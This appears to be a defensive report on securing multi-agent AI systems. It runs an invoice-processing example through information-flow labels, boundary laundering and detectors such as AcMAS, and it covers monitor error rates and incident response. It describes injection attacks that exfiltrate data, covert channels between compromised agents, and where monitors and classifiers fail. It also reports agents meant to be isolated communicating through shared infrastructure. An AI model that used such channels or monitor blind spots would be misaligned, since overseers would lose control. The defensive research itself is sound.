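FIDES can also label an answer with the type of value it may contain. If the quarantined model can answer only yes or no, the policy may let the planning model act on the answer, because an attacker can influence only one bit. The same reasoning supports the eight status codes. Costa and colleagues did not evaluate these restricted answers, so their results do not show how well the restrictions work.

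The evaluation used GPT-4o on AgentDojo. The table gives the number of successful attacks, leaving out cases that the benchmark misjudged, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Agent | Policy checks | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | No | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic | Yes | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
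| FIDES | No | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES | Yes | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy checks stopped every attack, even with the basic agent. FIDES makes the agent more useful under those checks. It completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent on average, because untrusted text that stayed in a variable did not lower the integrity of the context. The advantage rose to 16 points with o1, a model better at planning with variables. Newer models may narrow the remaining gap further.

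Some of the gap will remain because certain tasks are unsafe by design. In the banking suite, the user often asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as scheduling a payment. FIDES blocks that payment whether the file is genuine or forged, because it checks the file's source and not its content.

The zero results exclude attacks that changed only the wording of a summary, because those attacks were not counted as violations. FIDES tracks only direct flows of data, so an attacker who can see which tools an agent calls may be able to infer something about the secrets that influenced those calls.

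In tests of agents that operate a computer, a version of FIDES added 29.6 times the tokens of an undefended agent, while a version of CaMeL added 1.88 times. FIDES sends the whole history to the planning model at every step, while CaMeL plans once.

Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have tested defences of this kind mostly against fixed attacks. They ran an adaptive attack, designed with the defence in mind, on a related system called Progent, which checks tool calls against written rules. Progent reduced the average success rate of attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small model and one handwritten attack.

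### Why protecting each agent is not enough

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested what happens when several agents each use CaMeL. A coordinator worked with a database agent and a notification agent, all running on GPT-5.2. The user asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the information to an outside address.

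The database agent followed its plan and returned the records, including the planted instruction. The coordinator also followed its plan by summarising the records and asking the notification agent to send the summary to Julie. But the request included the summary, and the notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user. Its planning model read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

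Each agent had kept to a plan based on input it treated as trusted. The text lost its untrusted label when it passed from one agent to another, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call boundary laundering. In the invoice system, the same would happen if the coordinator copied the reader's summary into an assignment for the payer.

They also prove that the problem is general. If a system has at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted data, and agents can use any tool's result when they call another tool or agent, there is always some request for which untrusted data affects an agent's plan. The proof counts any influence, however small, so a status code counts as much as a planted paragraph.

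Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The coordinator could send the reviewer the instruction "Compare this invoice with its order" and put the invoice in a variable. The reviewer's planning model receives the instruction and the variable's name, but not the invoice. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the variables keep their tags when passed to the next agent.

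To test it, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among teams of agents and ran 949 attacked tasks for each model and defence:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
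| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

All the attacks that got past the individually protected agents used boundary laundering. The difference between 0.2% and 0.0% is small, and GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, so these attacks are probably too weak to measure the benefit. The Slack example is better evidence because it shows how individually protected agents fail and why separating instructions from data prevents that failure.

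Multi-CaMeL completes only slightly fewer tasks than CaMeL. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, CaMeL reduced it by 13.4 points and multi-CaMeL by another 0.85. Most failures occurred because the plan could not adapt to what the agents found. In some, an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the coordinator's program did not detect the substitution and continued.

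If the design works as intended, it should also limit the damage from a reader that an attacker fully controls. The coordinator treats everything the reader returns as untrusted data, so the reader can return false information but cannot give it instructions. A compromised coordinator is much more dangerous because the other agents trust its instructions. CaMeL and FIDES both assume that the planning model is not compromised, so neither helps if an attacker supplied that model's weights.

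Multi-CaMeL currently covers only systems arranged as a tree, in which each agent takes requests from one other agent. It does not cover shared memory or agents that write to each other freely. Like CaMeL, it does not track skipped steps, although it has no retry loop. The tests did not use security policies, so they don't show the downsides of using them in a system with several agents.

### Labels across handoffs

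Labels could solve the problem of the Halden Print exemption, which looked like the reviewer's own conclusion after three weeks in memory. The runtime labels the emailed invoice as untrusted. The reader has that email in its context, so its report gets the same label, and so do the coordinator's assignment and the reviewer's note. When the reviewer later opens the note, the label still shows that the claim depends on an outside email. For this to work, the runtime has to store the label with the note and prevent agents from editing it.

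Labels can track what a piece of content has influenced, even when none of its original words survive. If the reviewer rejects an invoice because of something it read in an email, the rejection depends on the email, even if the reviewer's whole reply is "no". *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods, likewise concludes that unsafe behaviour can arise from influence and not only from content.

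The drawback is that untrusted labels spread easily. Suppose 5% of the messages an agent reads are untrusted, independently of one another. The chance that its context is still fully trusted is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, after 20 messages and 8% after 50. In a busy system with long contexts, almost everything soon becomes untrusted, and the labels no longer help to decide which actions are safe. The operator must then either block most of the work or let untrusted contexts act. The first happened with the basic agent in the FIDES evaluation, which completed only 20% of Slack tasks once the policy checks were on.

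Fresh contexts and unopened variables slow this spread. The runtime can also try to estimate which inputs affected an output. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), some systems run the model with and without an input and compare the answers, while others ask a model to judge the influence. Running the model repeatedly is slow and uses a lot of compute, and the judging model can be wrong. *SafeFlow* (2026) tracks taint across several agents and applies fixed rules to the resulting labels. But it relies on models to interpret some of the agents' activity, so the same events can lead to different decisions in different runs.

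### Who may remove a label

An agent must not be able to remove the untrusted label from its own output, because an attacker who controlled the agent would remove it. Only people or ordinary software should be able to remove the label.

Software can remove a label after checking a value against a trusted record. If the account number in an invoice matches the supplier register, the payer can use the number from the register, no matter who wrote the invoice. This works only for values that are already in a trusted record.

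For everything else, a person can either approve each action or endorse the data. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email with ten to-do items, each requiring a consequential action. If the agent reads the email without endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and a person has to approve all ten actions. If the person endorses the email first, the agent can do all ten without asking again.

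The agent Prudentia builds on FIDES and gives the planning model the labels and policies that apply, so that the model can avoid opening untrusted data unnecessarily. On AgentDojo, Prudentia reduced the number of human interventions by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with existing designs. Without human help, it completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES.

Endorsement saves time but is riskier than approval, because someone who endorses an email vouches for everything in it, including text they may not have noticed. When approving a payment, they see the amount and the recipient. It would make sense for the invoice company to endorse a long list of harmless requests from a known colleague but to approve every change of bank account separately.

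Removing a confidentiality label is harder to get right, because whether a document may leave the company depends on the recipient and the purpose. Kolluri and colleagues therefore leave out label removal and have a person approve each disclosure. Garby and colleagues make every removal an explicit step in the program, so that an auditor can find it. In their language, marking data as trusted does not also make it public.

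The protection also depends on data being labelled correctly at the start. Narisetty and colleagues point out that most designs trust whatever the user types, so if a clerk pastes text from a supplier's email into a request, any attacker's text in it is labelled as trusted. They also note that FIDES, as deployed, trusts data that has no label, so one forgotten label can undo the protection. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer but would block more legitimate work.

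Labels are harder to rely on when agents belong to different organisations. As Reid and colleagues observe, a company can fully control a system only if it governs every agent in it. If a supplier's agent sends a message that it has labelled as trusted, the invoice company has no reason to accept that label and should mark the message as untrusted on arrival.

### Paraphrasing as a weaker measure

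A simpler measure is to have another model paraphrase untrusted text before the agents read it. Paraphrasing can break up forged message boundaries and remove the stylistic cues that make a model mistake someone else's text for its own. It doesn't require labels, a new interpreter or a fixed format.

Paraphrasing gives little protection against a false fact, because a good paraphrase preserves meaning. "Halden Print is exempt from purchase orders" might become "Purchase orders are not required for Halden Print", which is just as harmful. The paraphrasing model also reads the attacker's original text, so the attacker may take control of it.

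*Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) tested paraphrasing as a defence against injected instructions written to resemble ordinary professional text. Across three model families, fewer attacks succeeded with paraphrasing than with Llama Guard 4, a model that screens text for harmful content, and paraphrasing did not make the agents refuse more legitimate requests. The defences' benefit depended strongly on the model. A defence that halved attack success on Claude Haiku could make no difference on Llama 3.1 8B.

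No defence of this kind removed the risk from financial documents, which is a poor result for a system that processes invoices. The paper used only 90 trials for most comparisons, and its documents were invented and shorter than real ones. Paraphrasing is a reasonable extra layer where an agent has to read free text, but the operator should still label the paraphrase as untrusted.

### Channels nobody counted

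Isolation blocks only the channels its designers identified, and they can easily miss a folder, calendar or ticket queue that one agent can change and another can read. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that agents OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had communicated through shared infrastructure in July.

One danger of an unintended channel is that if an honest agent reads text from a shared resource, an attacker can plant content there, just as in an email. The invoice company might replace the reader's reports with three fields but still let the reader rename attachments in a folder that the reviewer opens. A file name can hold a whole sentence, so the reader could still send the reviewer instructions.

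Two compromised agents can communicate without a place to write text if they agree on a code in which any visible change stands for a bit. At one bit per minute, they could exchange 1,440 bits a day, enough for 180 typed characters. Limiting such a channel to a low rate helps prevent the theft of a large database, but does much less to stop the agents from passing on a short instruction or a password. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite work warning that traditional methods of listing hidden channels and reducing their capacity may not be enough for agents that act strategically.

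The operator can still remove many of these channels by listing every resource that at least two agents can reach and at least one can change, then making some of them read-only and giving each agent its own copy of others. The invoice company, for example, could give the reader a temporary folder that the runtime deletes after each invoice. Where agents need to share something they can all change, such as the supplier notes, the runtime should treat each entry as a message with a sender, a label and a restricted format.

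## How well does monitoring find a compromised agent, and what must follow?

Even a well-isolated reader can put a false amount in its report or use a channel that nobody listed. The operator therefore also needs records that show when an agent starts behaving differently, and a plan for responding.

### What the operator can watch

The runtime delivers every message and runs every tool, so it can record both. The operating system can record lower-level activity, such as which files a program opens.

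| What to watch | What it can reveal | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Message content | Hidden instructions, requests to repeat a text, claims that someone has already approved | A plausible wrong amount |
| Who contacts whom | The reader suddenly writing to the payer, or one sentence passing through several agents | A lie sent to the usual recipient |
| Tool calls | Searches for passwords, emails to unusual addresses | A permitted call with a false detail in it |
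| System events | Programs, file access and network connections that no tool call explains | Anything that happens only in text |
| Departures from the task | The reader opening a contract when its task is invoice 731 | Harm done while following the task |

Text that spreads between agents is easiest to detect in message content and contact patterns. If three agents mention the same purchase-order exemption within an hour, the operator can notice the repetition without knowing whether the exemption is real. Misused permissions show up best in tool calls and system events. A false report leaves the least evidence, because the reporting agent opens the right email, writes to the right agent and uses no unusual tool.

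*Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* warns that the usual measures of system health can look normal while an attacker fully controls an agent. It also recommends linking the records of messages and tool calls to those of system events. A system log might show that a program uploaded a file at 14:03, but not whether a clerk's request or text in an invoice led to the upload. AgentSight, a tool the paper cites, makes this link on Linux by capturing both an agent's exchanges with its model and the system events, then matching each model response to what the computer did next.

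Reliable sender names make all these records more useful. If the reader could write under the reviewer's name, the records would attribute its odd messages to the reviewer, and the operator might stop an honest agent. With message framing, the runtime can compare each agent's new messages with what is normal in that agent's own history. But an alert about the coordinator may still concern a sentence that the coordinator copied from the reader.

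### G-Safeguard

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats a team of agents as a graph, in which each agent is a point and each channel between two agents is a line. After every round of conversation, its detector converts the messages from each agent and on each line into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A graph neural network, which combines information about each point with information about its neighbours, then estimates the probability that each agent is under attack. If the probability is high, the system cuts the agent's outgoing links.

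The researchers trained the detector on conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents, with the attackers labelled, and also tested it on teams running other models. They measured the share of agents that gave wrong or malicious answers. In a chain of GPT-4o-mini agents answering common-sense questions, this share rose from 29% to 46% over three rounds without the detector, and ended at 28% with it. The detector had learned from teams of eight agents, but it also worked on teams of 65, where the final share was 12% with it and 51% without it.

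Results were uneven for attacks through tools. In a chain of DeepSeek-V3 agents, the share was 43% with or without the detector. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, it was 29% with the detector and 21% without.

Wang and colleagues also report that the detector recognised attackers with more than 80% accuracy in teams whose agents had different roles. This figure is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. If it counts honest agents as well as attackers, a detector that never raised an alarm would score 87.5% in a team of eight with one attacker. The researchers acknowledge that the attack has already compromised other agents by the time the detector identifies an attacker.

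### Detectors from 2026

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, supply false-alarm rates for G-Safeguard and for BlindGuard, a similar detector that learns without labelled attacks. They compared both with their own detector, AcMAS, which looks at the activations of each agent's model instead of its messages. AcMAS averages the activations from normal runs into a reference $\mu$, then measures how far an agent's current activations $h$ point away from it:

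$$\delta = 1-\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}\cdot\mu.$$

AcMAS treats the agent as compromised if $\delta$ is above 0.12. Lowering this threshold to 0.08 increased the false-alarm rate to 12%, while raising it to 0.16 made AcMAS miss 15% of compromised agents.

The tests covered disguised prompt injections, misleading tool results and poisoned memories. In some runs all agents took turns in fixed rounds. In others, each agent acted as soon as its next task was ready, as the invoice agents do. The ranges below cover five sets of attacks:

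| Detector | Compromised agents found (fixed rounds) | Honest agents flagged (fixed rounds) | Compromised agents found (no rounds) | Honest agents flagged (no rounds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | 78–82% | 20–26% | 49–55% | 45–50% |
| BlindGuard | 59–63% | 30–35% | 37–42% | 52–56% |
| AcMAS | 93–95% | 4–6% | 92–94% | 5–7% |

When agents did not communicate in fixed rounds, G-Safeguard did little better than chance, and BlindGuard flagged honest agents more often than compromised ones. Xu and colleagues explain that graph detectors learn from conversations held in fixed rounds, and that delayed messages disrupt the patterns they rely on. However, the comparison comes from the developers of the detector that performed best, and the results for G-Safeguard and BlindGuard varied widely between runs.

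AcMAS learns only from normal runs, so its results give some evidence of how well it detects attacks it has not seen, although the researchers set its threshold on a separate set of test cases. It came close to its best performance with about 50 normal runs. Like the probes described earlier, it needs access to the model's activations, and it does worse at first when the agents move to a new kind of work.

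G-Safeguard and BlindGuard judge agents by messages they have already sent. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead checks each message before delivery. A graph neural network estimates how the message would affect every agent over several rounds, and a second network reconstructs the resulting states. The second network was trained only on normal runs, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the message is unusual. In a pilot with six agents, an attack through one agent's tool changed no agent's state by more than 3%, but changed the combined state of the team by 52%. The detector therefore also tests the team as a whole.

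SAIGuard blocks messages from outside that it flags. When it flags a message altered between two honest agents, it deletes the message and asks the sender to rewrite it. In the invoice system, message framing already prevents such alterations, and asking a compromised reader to rewrite its report would only produce another report from the attacker.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, monitored messages in a system of six agents and detected 84% of attempts to spread injected instructions through the coordinating agent. Their workshop slides give no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear whether the monitor would be usable in practice. Attackers who adapt to a defence tend to do much better than a fixed set of attacks, with success rates above 85% against single defences in Paul and Nandy's summary. Operators should therefore expect the monitor to detect less than 84% of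 a determined attacker's attempts.

### Learning without labelled examples

The best detectors often depend on labelled examples of what they must find, and a company that has never noticed a compromised agent has none. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by comparing 25 detection methods on 17,180 actions of agents solving escape-room puzzles. Software labelled each action exactly by checking it against the known correct result. About 20% of the actions were wrong. These were ordinary mistakes, not attacks, but a false report from a compromised reader may look much the same.

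Each method's score is how often it ranks a wrong action as more suspicious than a correct one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The best method scored 0.88 with a full set of labels. G-Safeguard scored 0.83, and still reached 0.80 with labels for only 5% of the errors. The best method that learned only from correct actions scored 0.70. Language models that judged the actions without examples scored between 0.54 and 0.60, and cost about a hundred times as much to run as conventional detectors.

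*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) shows the same trade-off among detectors that monitor agents' actions. TraceAegis needs labelled runs but checks new ones without a language model, while SentinelAgent needs no labels but uses a language model to oversee the agents.

Errors also became easier to find as they spread. When one mistake led to others, the methods found the original up to 4 percentage points less often than a similar mistake on its own. With full labels, they found mistakes in the middle of a chain 12 points more often. In the invoice system, the first alert may therefore be about the reviewer, even though the problem started with the reader.

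### Checks when agents hand over work

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode of the company's coding agent in which a classifier, instead of the user, decides whether to allow risky actions. The classifier also runs when the main agent delegates work to a subagent and again when the subagent returns its results.

When the main agent delegates a task, the classifier compares it with the user's actual request before the subagent starts, and can refuse it. The check happens at this point because the subagent receives the main agent's instruction as if it came from the user, so a monitor inside the subagent would treat any task as authorised.

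When the subagent returns its results, the classifier reviews everything the subagent did, because something the subagent read may have compromised it. If the classifier finds a problem, it puts a warning in front of the results but still delivers them. The main agent's model then has to decide what to do with suspicious text it has already read. For payments, it would be safer to hold the results until someone has checked them.

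The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agents' tool calls. Anthropic removes the agents' explanations so that the agents cannot argue for a bad action, and removes tool results because they may contain injected instructions. This works well for catching dangerous commands but not false reports. If the email-reading agent opens the right email but reports the wrong amount, its tool calls are all normal, so the return check produces no warning.

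The post gives no error rates for the handoff checks themselves, but it does for the classifier's decisions on actions. A fast first stage leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage looks again at whatever the first one blocked:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Invented data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

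The second stage removed most false alarms but let more dangerous actions through. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of a classifier on unseen attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, gave Anthropic one set of attacks that had worked and withheld another. After Anthropic improved the classifier, it caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%.

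In a second outside test, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance. Anthropic, which sells the product, commissioned the test.

### 210 alerts for ten malicious messages

Suppose the company's agents exchange 10,000 messages a day and 10 of them are malicious. A monitor detects 97% of malicious messages and raises a false alarm on 2% of the others. On an average day it produces

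$$10\times0.97=9.7 \ \text{real alerts} \quad\text{and}\quad 9{,}990\times0.02=199.8 \ \text{false ones}.$$

Of about 210 alerts, only about 10 are real. If $\pi$ is the share of messages that are malicious, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}.$$

In this example, only 4.6% of alerts are real. When malicious messages are this rare, the false-alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate. Perfect detection would add only 0.3 real alerts a day, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would remove about 190 false alerts a day. If AcMAS's false-alarm rate of 5% to 7% applied to every message, the company would get 500 to 700 false alerts a day.

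This problem is hard to see in tests that contain many attacks. If 20% of messages were malicious, 92% of the alerts from the monitor in the example would be correct.

At five minutes per alert, checking all 210 would take more than 17 hours a day. People also get worse at this kind of work as they do more of it. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but a clerk who has just dismissed 50 false alarms is in a similar position.

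The company can make its alerts more useful by monitoring fewer, more important events. Suppose it makes 200 payments a day, and each of the 10 malicious messages leads to one of them. A monitor that checks only payments, with the same error rates, would produce about 14 alerts, about 10 of them real. It would miss leaked prices and false notes in memory, so those would need separate checks.

Even 97% detection lets about 110 malicious messages a year through.

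### Monitors that miss the same things

Adding a second monitor seems an easy way to catch the rest. The chance that both monitors miss an attack is

$$P(A \text{ misses})\times P(B \text{ misses}\mid A \text{ misses}).$$

If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks independently, together they miss 1%. But if the second misses 60% of the attacks that get past the first, together they miss 6%. Adding monitors also increases false alarms. At about 10,000 messages a day, three independent monitors that each raise a false alarm on 2% of messages produce almost 590 false alerts a day.

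Anthropic's study with the testers shows the effect in real data. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and missed 116. If the testers had been equally likely to catch any dangerous command, they would have caught about 16 of those 116, but they caught only 6. Requiring approval from both the classifier and the testers would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Like the five voting reviewers described earlier, monitors tend to share blind spots when they run on the same model or rely on the same report. Monitors can also share blind spots when they have learned from the same examples.

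Auto mode therefore gives its two layers different information. The first scans incoming text for injected instructions and adds a warning if it finds any. The second never receives that text and checks only the agent's actions. An injection has to get past the first layer and then produce an action that the second allows. A false invoice amount can still get past both, because it contains no instruction and requires no forbidden action.

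### Stopping the agent and revoking its credentials

The company cannot shut down an agent 210 times a day, so its response should depend on the strength of the evidence. Any alert can justify holding a message for a few minutes. Stopping an agent should require stronger evidence, such as several alerts about the same agent or a report that someone has confirmed to be false.

Suppose hidden instructions in invoice 702 take over the reader on Monday. On Wednesday afternoon, a clerk follows up on an alert about invoice 731 and finds that the reader has reported the wrong bank account. By then the reader has reported on 30 invoices. The reviewer has approved 26 of them, and the payer has paid 19 and scheduled the other 7 for Friday.

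The runtime should first stop the reader and any sub-agents it has started, and pause the seven scheduled payments. Cutting the reader's links to other agents, as G-Safeguard does, would not be enough, because the reader could still send emails. The runtime should also keep a copy of the reader's context and logs, since they may show when the compromise began.

Stopping an agent can stop the whole team. Xu and colleagues tested a team of five agents that each handled one step in answering a question. When G-Safeguard cut off the agents it had flagged, the share of runs that produced an answer fell from 96% to 68%. AcMAS instead pushes a flagged agent's activations towards the normal reference and lets it continue, which kept the share at 96%. Letting a flagged agent continue may be acceptable for answering questions, but it is too risky for the reader agent, because the attacker's text is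 still in its context and the attacker may have copied its credentials.

A clerk can open invoices until a replacement is ready. If the compromise came from a tool or from the model's weights, a fresh copy of the reader would be compromised too, so the company has to find the cause before starting one.

Next, the company revokes the reader's signing key, mailbox login, access tokens and anything else it could use to prove its identity or gain access. It should also change any passwords that appeared in emails the reader opened. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* proposes that a monitoring alert should automatically replace an agent's keys or revoke all its credentials. Certificates that expire quickly help, because a revoked agent cannot renew them. But until a certificate expires, other agents will still accept it unless they check a list of revoked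 identities at every new connection. The runtime also has to close connections that are already open. Given the number of false alarms, fully automatic revocation would suit only alerts that are very rarely wrong.

All this is fairly simple when one organisation runs every agent. It is harder when agents belong to different organisations, because the invoice company can revoke its own reader's key but cannot make a supplier's agent delete what the reader sent it.

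### Finding everything that came from the reader

The problem may have begun before Wednesday's alert, so the company has to look back through the reader's logs for the first sign of trouble. If it cannot find one, it should choose an earlier start date than seems necessary.

The company then works forwards from that point. Because the sender names are reliable, a search for the reader's messages finds all 30 reports, and the task field links each report to an approval and a payment. The company should also re-examine the four invoices that the reviewer rejected, since a false report can make a genuine invoice look wrong.

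A search by sender can miss decisions that the compromised agent influenced indirectly. Suppose the reviewer used one of the reader's reports to write a note in shared memory that Halden Print is exempt from purchase orders, then relied on that note to approve two paper invoices that a clerk had typed in by hand. The reader never handled those invoices, so only a record of what influenced each decision, such as a taint label, connects them to the reader. A search can also miss channels that nobody recorded, such as the shared infrastructure that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026.

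If the runtime has labelled nearly everything as derived from the reader, the company has to decide what to check first. It makes sense to start with payments it can still stop, then look at notes that other agents may open soon.

### Clearing memories, redoing the work and watching

The company then deletes the false note and anything agents have written based on it. Restoring the shared memory from a copy made before Monday is faster and more certain, but loses three days of legitimate notes. The reviewer and the coordinator also need fresh contexts before they resume work, because the reader's text may still be in their current ones and they could pass the false claim back to each other.

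Redoing the work means rereading all 30 invoices with a reader that would not fall for the same hidden instructions. This could be a clerk, or a replacement reader that can return only the three fixed fields and whose answers are checked against the supplier register. Suppose the new reports differ from the old ones for three invoices, two of which the payer has already paid. The reviewer then has to decide all 30 invoices again, as well as the two paper ones.

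Afterwards, the company should watch for any use of the revoked credentials. Such an alert is unusually reliable because no honest agent has a reason to use them. The company should also search new messages for the false claim about Halden Print, including reworded versions. A few days without signs of trouble prove little, since one agent in Emergence AI's experiment returned to a malicious address about 46 hours after the attack had ended. If a supplier invoices only every three months, the reviewer may not open a bad note about that supplier until the next invoice arrives.

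### What the company cannot undo

| What happened | What the company can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The payer scheduled one false payment | Cancel it | A delay in paying the real supplier |
| The payer sent two false payments | Ask the bank to recall the money | The loss, if the attacker has already moved it |
| The reader emailed one supplier's prices to another | Ask the recipient to delete them and tell the supplier | The recipient's knowledge of the prices |
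| The reviewer relied on a false exemption | Delete the note and review its decisions | Employees who heard of the exemption and still believe in it |

Shi and colleagues make the same point about leaks in general: finding the responsible agent afterwards does not recover the data. For payments, the company can give itself more time. If it had held every payment to a changed bank account for three days, it could still have cancelled any false ones after the clerk's discovery on Wednesday. But suppliers who really had changed banks would wait three days longer for their money.
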